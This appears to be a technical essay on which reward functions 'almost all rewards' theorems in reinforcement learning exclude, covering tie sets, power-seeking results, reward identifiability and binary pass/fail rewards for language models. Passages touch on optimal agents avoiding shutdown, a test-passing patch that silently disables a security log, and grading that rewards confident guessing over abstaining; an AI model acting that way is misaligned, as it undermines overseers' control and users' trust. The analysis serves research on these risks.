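# Sparse, symmetric and learned rewards as exceptions to "almost all reward functions" theorems

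## What "almost all reward functions" means and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a developer sets a system's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the system can be in. A policy is a way of acting, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as any policy can. Researchers have proved theorems about optimal policies without knowing the reward function in advance, and many of these hold for "almost all" reward functions. This means that the theorem may exclude some reward functions, as long as one drawn at random has zero probability of being among them.

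Developers, though, choose a specific reward function rather than drawing one at random. It is often very simple, such as 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A theorem about almost all reward functions may not apply to the one a developer chose.

The question matters for claims about power-seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. "Most" here refers to the permutations of a reward function, called its orbit; the supporting lemmas use "almost all" in the strict sense. Researchers still dispute how far such theorems establish instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and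 power-seeking*, argues that they fall short of the version that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on.

### Rewards and behaviour as lists of numbers

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses about the smallest MDP that contains a real choice. The agent begins in a start state, where one action takes it to state A and the other takes it to state B. It then stays there permanently.

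An agent that goes to A spends one step at the start and every later step at A. With γ = 0.9, the later steps have weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 9, so the agent's discounted visit counts for start, A and B are (1, 9, 0). Going to B gives (1, 0, 9). Such a list is called a visit distribution, although its entries add up to 1/(1−γ), here 10, not 1.

The reward function can also be written as a vector with one number for each state, (R(start), R(A), R(B)), which is a point in three-dimensional space. The value of a policy, meaning its expected total discounted reward, is then the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

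- Value of going to A = R(start) + 9 × R(A)
- Value of going to B = R(start) + 9 × R(B)

The proof needs only this setup. The environment and discount rate determine which visit distributions are possible, the developer picks the reward vector, and the best policy is the one whose visit distribution has the largest inner product with that vector.

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so two actions and three states make 2³ = 8 policies. From the start state, these policies produce only two visit distributions, because at A and at B both actions leave the agent where it is. Turner proves that every deterministic environment with more than one action has such duplicate policies. Here, a reward has a tie when two policies with *different* visit distributions are both optimal, so duplicates do not count. If different actions were enough for a tie, every state-based reward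 in the example would be tied, since the two actions at A are always equally good, and the claim that almost no reward has a tie would be false.

### Why the tied rewards have no volume

Going to A ties with going to B exactly when 9 × (R(A) − R(B)) = 0, that is, when R(A) = R(B). This equation describes a plane in the space of reward vectors.

1. Take two policies with different visit distributions, f and f′. For a reward vector r, their values f·r and f′·r are equal exactly when (f − f′)·r = 0.
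2. Because f and f′ differ, f − f′ is not the zero vector, so this is a genuine linear equation in r. Its solutions form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it.
3. A hyperplane has no volume. In the language of measure theory it has measure zero, and a random draw from any continuous distribution (one with a probability density) lands on it with probability 0.
4. An MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has N = |A|^|S| deterministic policies, hence at most N(N−1)/2 pairs of policies and no more hyperplanes than that. A finite number of sets without volume still has no volume when put together.

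Turner and colleagues prove the first three steps as a lemma and the last as its corollary. For the third step, they note that a hyperplane is convex and has no interior, meaning it contains no ball, however small, and that a convex set with no interior has measure zero. To see this in the example, suppose R(A) and R(B) are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They fall within 0.01 of each other with probability 0.0199, and within 0.001 with probability about 0.002. This probability shrinks to zero as the distance does, so the probability that they are exactly equal is zero.

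A reward on one of the hyperplanes gives two policies equal value, but they tie for optimal only if no other policy does better, so the rewards with tied optima are only part of the union. The argument also covers policies that act at random. The value of a mixture is an average of the values of deterministic policies, so if one visit distribution beats all the others, no mixture matches it. If two tie for optimal, all their mixtures do too, so infinitely many behaviours are optimal. In the extreme case, a constant reward makes every visit distribution optimal.

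All of this assumes a fixed discount rate γ. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.9 after one step, another gives a reward of 1 after two steps, and there are no other rewards. Their discounted values are 0.9γ and γ², which tie at γ = 0.9 and at no other rate between 0 and 1. Turner proves that for a given reward function, two visit distributions tie either at every discount rate or at no more than 2|S| − 1 of them. A developer who changes the discount rate therefore has to check for ties again.

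### Untied rewards are always close by

We can define a "small" set by volume or by topology. The topological definition depends on whether an arbitrarily small change is always enough to leave the set.

*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) shows how a small change to the reward can break ties between optimal policies when rewards depend on both state and action, not on state alone. The construction starts with any reward and any policy that is optimal for it, even if other policies are too, and adds a small bonus ε to the action this policy takes in each state. Following the policy collects the bonus at every step, so its value rises in every state by ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). An agent that departs from the policy for one step and then returns to it misses exactly one bonus. Before the change, such a departure could at best break even, so it now loses at least ε, which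 makes the chosen policy the only optimal one.

In the example, suppose A and B each give a reward of 1 and the start state gives 0, so that each route is worth 9. If the chosen policy goes to A and ε = 0.01, going to A becomes worth 9.1. An agent that goes to B and follows the chosen policy from then on gets 9.09, which is 0.01 less because it misses one bonus.

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, every tied reward has untied rewards arbitrarily close to it, so the untied rewards are *dense*. The tied set is also closed, because optimality is defined by "at least as good as" inequalities, which are preserved in the limit. A closed set whose complement is dense is not itself dense in any region of the space. A countable union of sets that are not dense in any region is called *meagre*, and the tied set is a simple case. The tied set is therefore small in both senses, meagre and of measure zero,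 although in general neither property implies the other.

When rewards depend only on the state, the bonus is not available, because it would have to reward one action and not the other in the same state. But the hyperplanes are closed and have no interior, so a small change to the reward function in a suitable direction moves it off all of them. In the example, raising R(A) from 1 to 1.01 is enough.

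State-based rewards cannot make every behaviour the only optimal one. If the agent in the example could move back and forth between A and B, then starting from A it could stay there, move to B for good, or alternate for ever. The visit distribution of alternating is a weighted average of the other two, with weight γ/(1+γ) on staying and 1/(1+γ) on moving. Its return under any state-based reward is therefore the same weighted average of their returns, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. So alternating is never the only optimal behaviour, and whenever it is optimal, staying and moving are optimal too. Turner and colleagues call such visit distributions dominated. A theorem that excludes ties therefore excludes every state-based reward under which a dominated behaviour is optimal. With rewards on actions, every deterministic policy is the only optimal one under some reward, as proved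 in the 2022 version of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

Ties between policies can also be hard to spot from the rewards. Batra shows how to build a reward that makes every action in every state optimal. The method assigns any target value to each state, then sets the reward for each action to the current state's target value minus the expected discounted target value of the next state. With target values of 0 at the start, 10 at A and 0 at B, this gives a reward of 1 per step at A, 0 at B, and −9 for going to A. The −9 exactly cancels the discounted value of reaching A, so all eight policies are optimal, although a developer glancing at the rewards could easily take A for the goal.

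### A small set is not the same as an exceptional set

The rewards that a given theorem leaves out are its exceptional set. For the uniqueness result above, that set consists of the tied rewards. (Some theorems leave out environments instead: Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, fix any non-constant reward and exclude a measure-zero set of environments.) Now suppose that a developer's reward is binary, with every entry 0 or 1. It is easy to slide between three different claims:

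- The set of all binary rewards is tiny.
- This particular reward lies in the theorem's exceptional set.
- The theorem's conclusion is false for this reward.

None of them implies the next.

A developer learns almost nothing from the fact that binary rewards form a tiny set. With three states, there are only eight binary reward vectors, and together they have zero volume. But any single reward vector also has zero volume, whether or not it contains ties, and so does the set of all reward vectors that a computer can store as ordinary floating-point numbers, because that set is finite. If belonging to a set with zero volume were enough to exempt a reward from a theorem of this kind, no such theorem would apply to any reward that anybody had actually written.

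Whether a reward is in the exceptional set depends on whether it produces a tie, and a binary reward may or may not produce one. In the earlier example of a single choice between A and B, with zero reward at the start, the reward can be written as (R(A), R(B)). The reward (1, 0) is binary but produces no tie, since going to A is worth 9 and going to B is worth 0, so the uniqueness theorem covers it just as it covers (0.7183, 0.2046). The rewards (1, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) both produce ties, though only the first is binary.

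A theorem about almost all rewards guarantees its conclusion only outside its exceptional set, so the conclusion may hold or fail for a reward inside the set. If the conclusion is that only one behaviour is optimal, it fails for (1, 1). Now suppose the agent has a third action at the start, which leads to an "off" state, with rewards listed in the order A, B, off. Under (1, 1, 0), going to A ties with going to B, but every optimal policy avoids the off state. A theorem on shutdown avoidance whose proof excluded all ties would not cover this reward, even though its conclusion would be true of it. Under (1, 0, 1), A ties with the off state, so not every optimal policy avoids shutdown. Both rewards are binary and tied, so these properties don't determine whether the conclusion holds, and each case has to be worked out directly.

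Conversely, if the conclusion of a correct theorem fails for a reward that meets the theorem's other conditions, that reward must be in the exceptional set.

A developer with a particular reward can start by writing down exactly what the theorem excludes, then check for ties caused by binary success tests, symmetric environments, shaping bonuses, and learned or rounded scores. The developer can then check how training affects any remaining ties, whether the claim still holds for "almost all" of the rewards they could have written, and how well published results on power-seeking and reward hacking hold for such rewards.

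## Stating exactly what a theorem excludes

Some "almost always" theorems exclude certain rewards, others exclude certain environments, and a few exclude nothing but assume that the agent breaks ties in a particular way. A developer can usually use the four questions below to tell from a theorem's statement and proof which kind it is, before calculating anything about the reward.

### What does "almost all" range over?

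The uniqueness result in the previous section holds the environment fixed and varies the reward. Harwood and colleagues instead fix any non-constant reward on states and vary the environment. An environment with n states and m actions is a list of nm rows of transition probabilities, one for each action in each state. Each row has n − 1 free entries, because its probabilities add up to 1. So an environment is also a point in ordinary space, with nm(n − 1) dimensions, and we can ask how much of that space consists of environments with ties.

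Harwood and colleagues prove that exactly one deterministic policy is optimal, except in a set of environments with measure zero. The hyperplane argument doesn't work here because a policy's value is not a linear function of the transition probabilities. But it is an analytic function of them, meaning that it equals a power series near each point. The difference in value between two policies is therefore also analytic, and an analytic function on this space is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. To rule out the first case, they need just one environment in which the two policies earn different amounts. They construct it by picking a state where the policies act differently, letting one policy's action there lead straight to the state with the highest reward, and letting the other policy's actions always lead to a random state.

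A sparse reward, such as 1 at a single goal state and 0 elsewhere, is not constant, so the theorem covers it. (The paper takes rewards strictly between 0 and 1, but rescaling a reward doesn't change how policies compare.) The theorem must exclude constant rewards because they make all policies tie in every environment.

The theorem may still not cover the developer's environment. A deterministic environment has transition probabilities of exactly 0, which puts it on the boundary of the space, and the boundary has no volume. As with binary rewards, this alone does not make it an exception. For example, take a deterministic environment with two states, only one of which gives a reward, where the agent can start in either and can always stay or switch. The only optimal policy is to switch into the rewarding state and stay there, so there is no tie. However, Harwood and colleagues discard the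 whole boundary when they extend the result to average reward per step, so that version does not cover any deterministic environment.

A maze with two equally short routes to the goal does have a tie. In the smallest such maze, the agent goes left or right from the start, passes through one corridor square, and reaches the goal, where it stays and collects a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 10, so each corridor square is worth 9 and each route is worth 8.1 from the start.

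Now make the floor slippery. Each attempt to leave the left-hand square fails with probability p, and each attempt to leave the right-hand square fails with probability q. After a failed attempt the agent is still in the corridor and tries again, so the value of the left-hand square satisfies

V = 0.9 × [(1 − p) × 10 + p × V], which gives V = 9(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the two squares are worth 8.90 and 8.78, and the two routes are worth 8.01 and 7.90 from the start. Only the left-hand route is now optimal, although the reward has not changed. The value falls steadily as the slip probability rises, so the routes tie only when p = q. In the square of possible pairs (p, q), this is a diagonal line, which has no area. But a developer who uses one slip probability throughout the simulator always chooses a point on that line, so the routes still tie. With p = q = 0.1, both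 are worth 8.01.

In some pairs of an environment and a reward, two routes tie. Both kinds of theorem concern the same set of tied pairs, but one fixes the environment and varies the reward, while the other fixes the reward and varies the environment. A developer has only one pair. If two routes tie in it, the reward is an exception for that environment and the environment is an exception for that reward.

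Whether the environment or the reward varies matters more for claims about which behaviour is common. Harwood and colleagues vary the environment and prove that, with n states and m actions, each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is the only optimal one in an equal share of environments. With three states and two actions, each policy's share is one eighth. The proof uses the fact that if one policy is optimal in some environment, any other policy is optimal in the environment made by swapping the transition probabilities of the two policies' actions in each state where they disagree. When the environment is fixed and the reward varies, the shares can be very unequal. In the previous section's example, no state-based reward made alternating between A and B the only optimal behaviour.

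Another result, by Batra, covers almost all environments with at least two states and at least one real choice. In these environments, an observer who knows which actions are optimal for every reward function of the state, action and next state can work out every transition probability. The theorem considers only environments in which all transition probabilities are positive, so deterministic mazes are outside its scope rather than among its exceptions. Its exceptions come from states with a single action. If every state has at least two actions, Batra proves that the transition probabilities can be recovered without exception, and this version includes deterministic mazes.

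### Are the rewards on states or on actions?

In the slippery maze, unequal slip probabilities determine the route, but more than one policy is still optimal. Every action at the goal keeps the agent there, so a policy that chooses "left" at the goal does exactly as well as one that chooses "right". Harwood and colleagues count policies, so for them an environment with duplicate actions like these is an exception.

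Batra's condition for a policy to be optimal under a state-based reward shows why changing the reward doesn't help. Take any state, and write P(π) for the row of transition probabilities of the action that the policy chooses there, P(a) for the row of some other action, and V for the list of the policy's values in each state. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P(π) − P(a)) · V ≥ 0

for every state and every alternative action. The current state's reward has cancelled out, because the agent receives it whatever it does. If the two rows are identical, the left-hand side is 0 for every reward.

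The effect of duplicate actions depends on where they occur. At the maze's goal, all actions do the same thing, as they did at A and B in the previous section, so every state-based reward has several optimal policies. In the corner of an ordinary grid, walking into either wall leaves the agent in place, and these two moves create several optimal policies only when staying in the corner is optimal. Staying is optimal for every reward that is highest in the corner, and these rewards form a set with positive volume. So even in the grid, it is false that almost every state-based reward has exactly one optimal policy.

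Lemma F.106 in Turner's dissertation states that the optimal visit distribution is unique, but not that the optimal policy is. A developer who only wants to know which states the agent will visit doesn't need the policy to be unique. But if two commands have the same effect on every state in the model, and one also leaves a record that the model omits, the developer can't use the lemma to predict which command the agent will use.

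With rewards on state-action pairs, the immediate rewards no longer cancel, and two duplicate actions tie only if the developer gives both the same reward. This equality is a single linear equation, so almost no state-action reward function satisfies it. But a developer can easily write one that does, for example a function that accepts an action as input but depends only on the state.

### Does the theorem rule out ties or settle them?

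A theorem can also allow ties and specify what the agent does about them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does this in a theorem about how much information a developer must supply to make a proxy reward safe. Rewards depend only on the outcome. The agent knows its environment and chooses a policy with the highest expected proxy reward, and several policies may tie for the highest.

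To settle ties, they number all possible probability distributions over outcomes in advance. Among the distributions that tie for best, the agent takes the one with the lowest number. If several policies lead to that distribution, it takes the policy with the lowest number. They call this consequentialist tie-breaking.

A toy problem in the paper can show how much the order of these two steps matters. A safe outcome is worth 1 and an unsafe one 0. Each outcome is independently safe with some probability, and each policy independently leads to a safe outcome with a higher probability. The difference reflects the idea that arbitrary behaviour is usually harmless (an untrained robot falls over and lies there), while competent pursuit of an arbitrary outcome is usually not. Suppose that 1% of outcomes and 90% of policies are safe, and that the proxy reward is constant, so all outcomes tie and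 all policies tie.

- Under the paper's rule, the agent brings about the lowest-numbered outcome within its reach, which is safe with probability 1%.
- If the agent took the lowest-numbered policy instead, the outcome would be safe with probability 90%.

The second rule would leave the theorem with nothing to prove. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe with a threshold that lies between two baselines, both of which assume a developer who chooses in complete ignorance. The upper baseline is the value of the best policy the developer could choose, here 0.9. The lower baseline is the value of optimising the best proxy reward the developer could choose, here 0.01. But the developer could choose a constant proxy, which under the second rule would raise the lower baseline to 0.9 as well, leaving no gap for the threshold.

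In the theorem, an agent whose proxy leaves a tie aims at an arbitrary outcome. The theorem assumes that the true reward is independent of the set of outcome distributions the agent can reach, and the proof needs the agent's choice to depend on the environment only through that set. Breaking ties by policy number would violate this requirement, because some policies may be more likely than others to have good outcomes. However, the theorem does not cover an agent that falls back on a harmless default when its proxy leaves a tie.

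Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest assuming that the agent has some fixed method of breaking ties and looking for a conclusion that holds whatever the method is. This kind of conclusion is the most useful for a developer who doesn't know how training will settle a tie, but it is also the hardest to prove.

### Is it the behaviour or the reward that remains unknown?

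When researchers call a reward function "ambiguous" or "not identifiable", they can mean that it does not determine the agent's behaviour. This happens when the reward has a tie, a case that theorems about almost all rewards do not cover. They can also mean that the agent's behaviour does not determine the reward, which is usually true. This is a central difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from what it does.

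The smallest example has one state and two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂, so the possible rewards fill a plane. Suppose an observer knows that the agent uses every optimal action at least some of the time. If the agent takes only action 1, the observer can conclude that r₁ > r₂, which leaves half of the plane. If the agent mixes the two actions, the observer can conclude that r₁ = r₂, which leaves only a line. Behaviour therefore narrows down the reward most when the two actions are tied, which is also when the reward does not determine behaviour.

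The same pattern holds in larger environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes all the rewards that fit the behaviour of an agent that uses every optimal action. For rewards on state-action pairs, this description extends the previous section's method for making every action optimal. Each state can have any target value. Each action the agent takes has the reward that the method gives for those values, and each action it does not take has a reward that is lower than the method gives by any positive amount.

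This leaves one free number for each state and one for each unused action. If the agent uses exactly one action in each state, there are |S| × |A| free numbers, one per entry of the reward, so the set of matching rewards has positive volume. Each additional optimal action removes one dimension. With one state and two actions, the half-plane has two dimensions and the line has one.

The comparison changes if the observer already knows something about how the developer writes rewards. Suppose both rewards have to be 0 or 1. An observer who sees only action 1 can then conclude that the rewards are (1, 0), but a mixture, which indicates a tie, is less informative because the rewards could be either (0, 0) or (1, 1).

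These results depend heavily on the agent using all its optimal actions. If the agent might break ties by always taking action 1, then seeing action 1 shows only that r₁ ≥ r₂. The observer could settle on (1, 1) when the true reward is (1, 0). A second agent optimising (1, 1) could then take action 2 every time, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the other rules they consider for choosing among optimal actions, the observer cannot in general recover even the set of optimal policies.

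The observer also needs to know what the agent would do in every state. Recordings cover only the states the agent visits, and Skalse and colleagues show that this leaves the reward in the other states much less constrained.

The zero reward is an extreme case because it makes every action optimal. If the observer assumes only that the agent is optimal, the zero reward fits any behaviour. If the observer also assumes that the agent uses all its optimal actions, the zero reward fits only when the agent mixes every available action in every state. The observer then knows that all policies have the same value, and so knows the complete ranking of policies. Optimal behaviour rarely reveals that much. For example, if an agent with three actions in one state takes only action 1, the observer can't tell whether action 2 is better than action 3.

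Real demonstrators make mistakes, so researchers often assume a noisy agent that takes better actions more often. In the one-state example, the Boltzmann model makes the logarithm of the odds of action 1 against action 2 proportional to r₁ − r₂. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the agent takes action 1 about 73% of the time, then r₁ − r₂ = 1. This equation also defines a line, so with a noisy agent the observer no longer learns more from a tie than from any other reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity is the same for every reward, so there is no exceptional set. The ambiguity consists of potential shaping (a kind of bonus that never changes which policies are optimal) and any changes that preserve each action's expected reward.

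Noisy agents with opposite goals can still behave almost identically when their rewards are near zero. In the same model, an agent with reward (0.01, 0) takes action 1 about 50.25% of the time, and an agent with reward (0, 0.01) takes it about 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards to have a fixed size does not solve this problem. For example, adding 1 to each entry gives (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), which are the same size, not close to zero, and just as hard to tell apart.

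Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and Kim and colleagues (2021) also study when behaviour determines the reward, and their conditions mainly concern the agent and the environment. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and co-authors assume that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, and that the reward depends only on the state and action. They reduce the ambiguity about the reward by combining observations from several environments. Skalse and colleagues note that Kim and co-authors study particular classes of tasks, so they also restrict the environment rather than exclude a negligible set of rewards.

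A two-state example shows how a second environment helps, using an agent of the kind that Cao and co-authors assume. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. The agent's behaviour there leaves two free numbers in the reward, one for each state. In the second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped in one of the states. Solving the equations for both environments together leaves only one free number, a constant added to every entry of the reward. A second environment identical to the first would still have left two, so the exceptions here are pairs of environments.

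Other results in this area hold for every reward, not just almost every reward. Skalse and Abate consider rewards that can depend on the next state. They prove that, whatever the true reward is, the rewards that fit the behaviour in the original environment include pairs that differ about as much as their measure allows once the transition probabilities change even slightly. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1,000 for one and −1,000 for the other has the same expected value as no reward at all. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the expected reward becomes 20, or −20 if the two rewards are swapped, and larger rewards would widen the gap further.

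Yet even a theorem about every reward may fail to apply to a narrower family of rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that this theorem no longer applies if the true reward and the inferred reward both depend only on the state and action. Their similar theorem about changes in the discount rate no longer applies if both rewards are as sparse as possible, with a reward for only a single transition.

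The table lists what the main theorems in this section range over and what they exclude.

| Theorem | Ranges over | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, Lemma F.106: one optimal visit distribution | Rewards, for a fixed environment and discount rate | Rewards for which two visit distributions tie for best |
| Harwood and colleagues: one optimal policy | Environments, for a fixed non-constant reward on states | Environments in which two policies tie for best, including through duplicate actions |
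| Batra: optimal actions reveal the transition probabilities | Environments with at least two states, at least one real choice and only positive transition probabilities | A measure-zero set of environments, all with some single-action state |
| Marklund and colleagues: a safe proxy needs a lot of information | A probability distribution over rewards and environments | No tied rewards, but any agent that settles ties by a different rule |
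| Skalse and colleagues: which rewards fit optimal behaviour | All rewards, for a fixed environment and discount rate | No rewards, but any agent that leaves some optimal actions unused |

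## Binary task-success rewards: counting the ties

The reward (1, 0) in the choice between A and B was binary but had no ties. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a short construction that produces such rewards in any environment. Choose a set of acceptable actions for each state, with at least one action in every set. Then give a reward of 0 for acceptable actions and −1 for all others. An agent that takes only acceptable actions gets a total of 0, and any departure costs something, so the optimal policies are exactly those that stay within the chosen sets. If each set contains one action, only one policy is optimal. (Adding 1 to every entry turns the two values into 0 and 1 without changing how policies compare.)

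They also prove a converse that makes ties easy to count. For any reward function, each state has a set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from these sets. The number of optimal deterministic policies is therefore the product of these sets' sizes.

The construction puts rewards on actions, but a binary reward on states can also be free of ties. Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of five squares, and stays in place if it steps into an end wall. The right-hand square gives 1 per step and the others give 0. With γ = 0.9, the squares are worth 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 from left to right, so stepping right is the only optimal action in every square. The smallest gap is in the left-hand square, where stepping right is worth 6.56 and stepping into the wall is worth 5.90. Stepping right would remain the only optimal action everywhere even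 if every entry of the reward changed by up to 0.03, so this sparse binary reward lies inside a region of rewards without ties.

### A grid with 65,536 optimal policies

Ties appear whenever the agent can reach the goal by several equally short routes. Suppose it starts in the top left corner of a 5 by 5 grid and the goal is in the bottom right corner. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Once it reaches the goal, it stays there whatever it does and collects a reward of 1 per step. All other cells give 0.

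The shortest routes from the start have eight steps, four to the right and four down, so with γ = 0.9 each is worth 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30. The agent can make these moves in any order, which gives 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 routes. The table shows the number of shortest routes to the goal from each cell. Each number outside the bottom row and right-hand column is the sum of the numbers to its right and below it.

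| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 70 (start) | 35 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | goal |

Moving right and moving down are both optimal in the 16 cells with a number above 1, while only one move is optimal in the other eight cells outside the goal. An optimal deterministic policy therefore makes 16 independent choices between two actions, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies if the four interchangeable actions at the goal are counted as one. From the top left corner, these policies produce only 70 different visit distributions, one for each route, because choices in cells that the agent never enters have no effect. If the agent can start in any cell, all 65,536 visit distributions are different.

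Some conclusions hold for all the tied policies. For example, they all reach the goal from the start in eight steps. But 36 of the 70 routes pass through the centre cell and 34 avoid it, so a developer who has put something fragile there can't tell from the reward whether the agent will run into it.

Ties like these are common in mazes and can be useful. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) studies mazes with rectangular obstacles where each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. It uses the choice among optimal policies to construct one that a small decision tree can represent. It also shows that the optimal policy stays the same when every move is equally likely to fail, as in the slippery maze.

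### How many equations the grid reward satisfies

Each tie restricts a reward to a hyperplane, and the grid reward lies in the intersection of several. The codimension of that intersection is the number of independent equations a reward must satisfy to keep all the ties.

The reward is a vector of 25 numbers, one for each cell. For any two-by-two block of cells, two shortest routes can differ only inside the block, where one goes right and then down and the other goes down and then right. The first route visits the block's top right cell at the same time step as the second visits its bottom left cell, so the routes tie only if these two cells have equal rewards. The grid contains 16 such blocks, which gives 16 equations.

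Each equation links two neighbouring cells on the same anti-diagonal, meaning a line of cells that runs from lower left to upper right. Together, the equations force the reward to be constant along every anti-diagonal. This is also enough to keep the ties, because every shortest route crosses the nine anti-diagonals in the same order and so collects the same rewards. The rewards that keep all the ties therefore form a 9-dimensional subspace of the 25-dimensional space, with codimension 25 − 9 = 16. (Rewards in this subspace that are far from the original may make some other behaviour better than heading for the goal, but small changes won't.)

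A random draw has zero probability of landing on either a hyperplane or this smaller subspace, but its probability of landing close to one depends on the codimension. Halving a small tolerance roughly halves the probability that the draw lands within that tolerance of a single hyperplane, and divides the corresponding probability for the 9-dimensional subspace by about 2¹⁶.

The number of tied policies does not determine the codimension. If the goal is in the centre of the grid and the agent can start anywhere, the 16 cells outside the goal's row and column still have two optimal moves each. There are again 65,536 optimal policies, but the codimension is only 14 because two of the 16 equations are redundant. The four cells next to the goal form a ring in which each must have the same reward as the next, so the last of these four equations follows from the other three. The eight cells at distance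 two form a second ring, which also has one redundant equation.

These counts assume a discount rate below 1. Without discounting, a reward of 1 per step at the goal would add up to infinity, so the undiscounted version needs a different reward, such as a single reward of 1 on arrival. Routes of 8 steps and 800 steps then both earn 1, and every policy certain to reach the goal is optimal. Each deterministic policy that reaches the goal from every cell corresponds to a spanning tree of the grid, a set of links that connects all the cells without forming a loop. The 5 by 5 grid has 557,568,000 spanning trees, so removing the discount multiplies the number of optimal policies by more than 8,000. Subtracting 1 per move, as Mansour and colleagues do, would bring the number back to 65,536.

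### Every output that passes is optimal

Developers now use similar rewards to train language models. A model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a program then checks the answer, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. With a binary verifiable reward, the answer gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

A language model defines a probability distribution over outputs, so its expected reward is the probability that its output passes. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every distribution confined to passing outputs therefore has the maximum expected reward of 1. A model that always writes the same correct answer does as well as one that varies its answer among all the correct ones. In Dymetman's toy example, three of five outputs pass. The optimal distributions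 are all the ways to divide a probability of 1 among these three outputs, and together these distributions form a triangle. With K passing outputs, the set of optimal distributions has K − 1 dimensions.

The codimension is also K − 1 if the reward assigns a separate number to each complete output. This can be far larger than in the grid, where different routes share cells and so share rewards. If a developer scored each of the 70 routes separately, keeping them all tied would take 69 equations instead of 16. Language models resemble the separately scored routes, because once two texts differ, they stay different whatever is written next. For example, a ten-sentence solution with two acceptable wordings for each sentence has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 passing versions, so the codimension is 1,023.

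Passing outputs can differ in many ways that may matter to a developer but do not affect the reward, such as language. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained using only rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers, and that DeepSeek added later stages of training on example answers and human preferences to avoid this.

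Length and reasoning are harder cases because they can affect whether an answer passes. If longer reasoning raises a model's pass rate from 70% to 71%, long and short reasoning do not tie in expected reward, even though the checker ignores length. A long passing answer still ties with a short passing answer, and two models with the same pass rate also tie.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, provide evidence of how much freedom a reward for the final answer alone leaves. They used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 55.8%, and average length rose from 5,727 to 6,936 tokens. A judge model classed only 57% of the reasoning steps as useful.

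They also trained a model in two stages, the second of which scored correct answers on the quality and brevity of their reasoning. In that stage, average accuracy barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.4%, while average response length fell from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens. Models with almost the same success rate can therefore differ by about a sixth in average response length, and a reward for correct answers alone would hardly distinguish them.

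Side effects can be a more serious problem. Suppose two software patches pass the same tests, but one also switches off a security log that none of the tests examine. Both patches score 1, so both are optimal. A guarantee that the log stays on would have to hold for every patch that passes. Which of the tied outputs a model learns to produce depends on the training method, which a later section covers.

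### "I don't know" ties with a wrong answer

Binary rewards also create ties among failures. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a confident falsehood.

Binary grading gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, 0, which makes guessing the better policy. A guess that has probability p of being right has an expected score of p. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under binary grading, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. For example, if a model considers all 365 dates equally likely to be someone's birthday, each guess has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.27%, so all the guesses tie with one another and beat abstaining.

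A tie for the lowest reward does not put a reward function in the exceptional set of a uniqueness theorem. For example, a model might assign one answer a 60% chance of being correct and another a 30% chance. If each answer can be written in only one way, the only optimal response is to guess the first, and the theorem covers this case.

Penalizing errors makes a wrong answer score lower than an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 points for abstaining. Answering and abstaining tie in expected score only when the model's confidence is exactly 75%.

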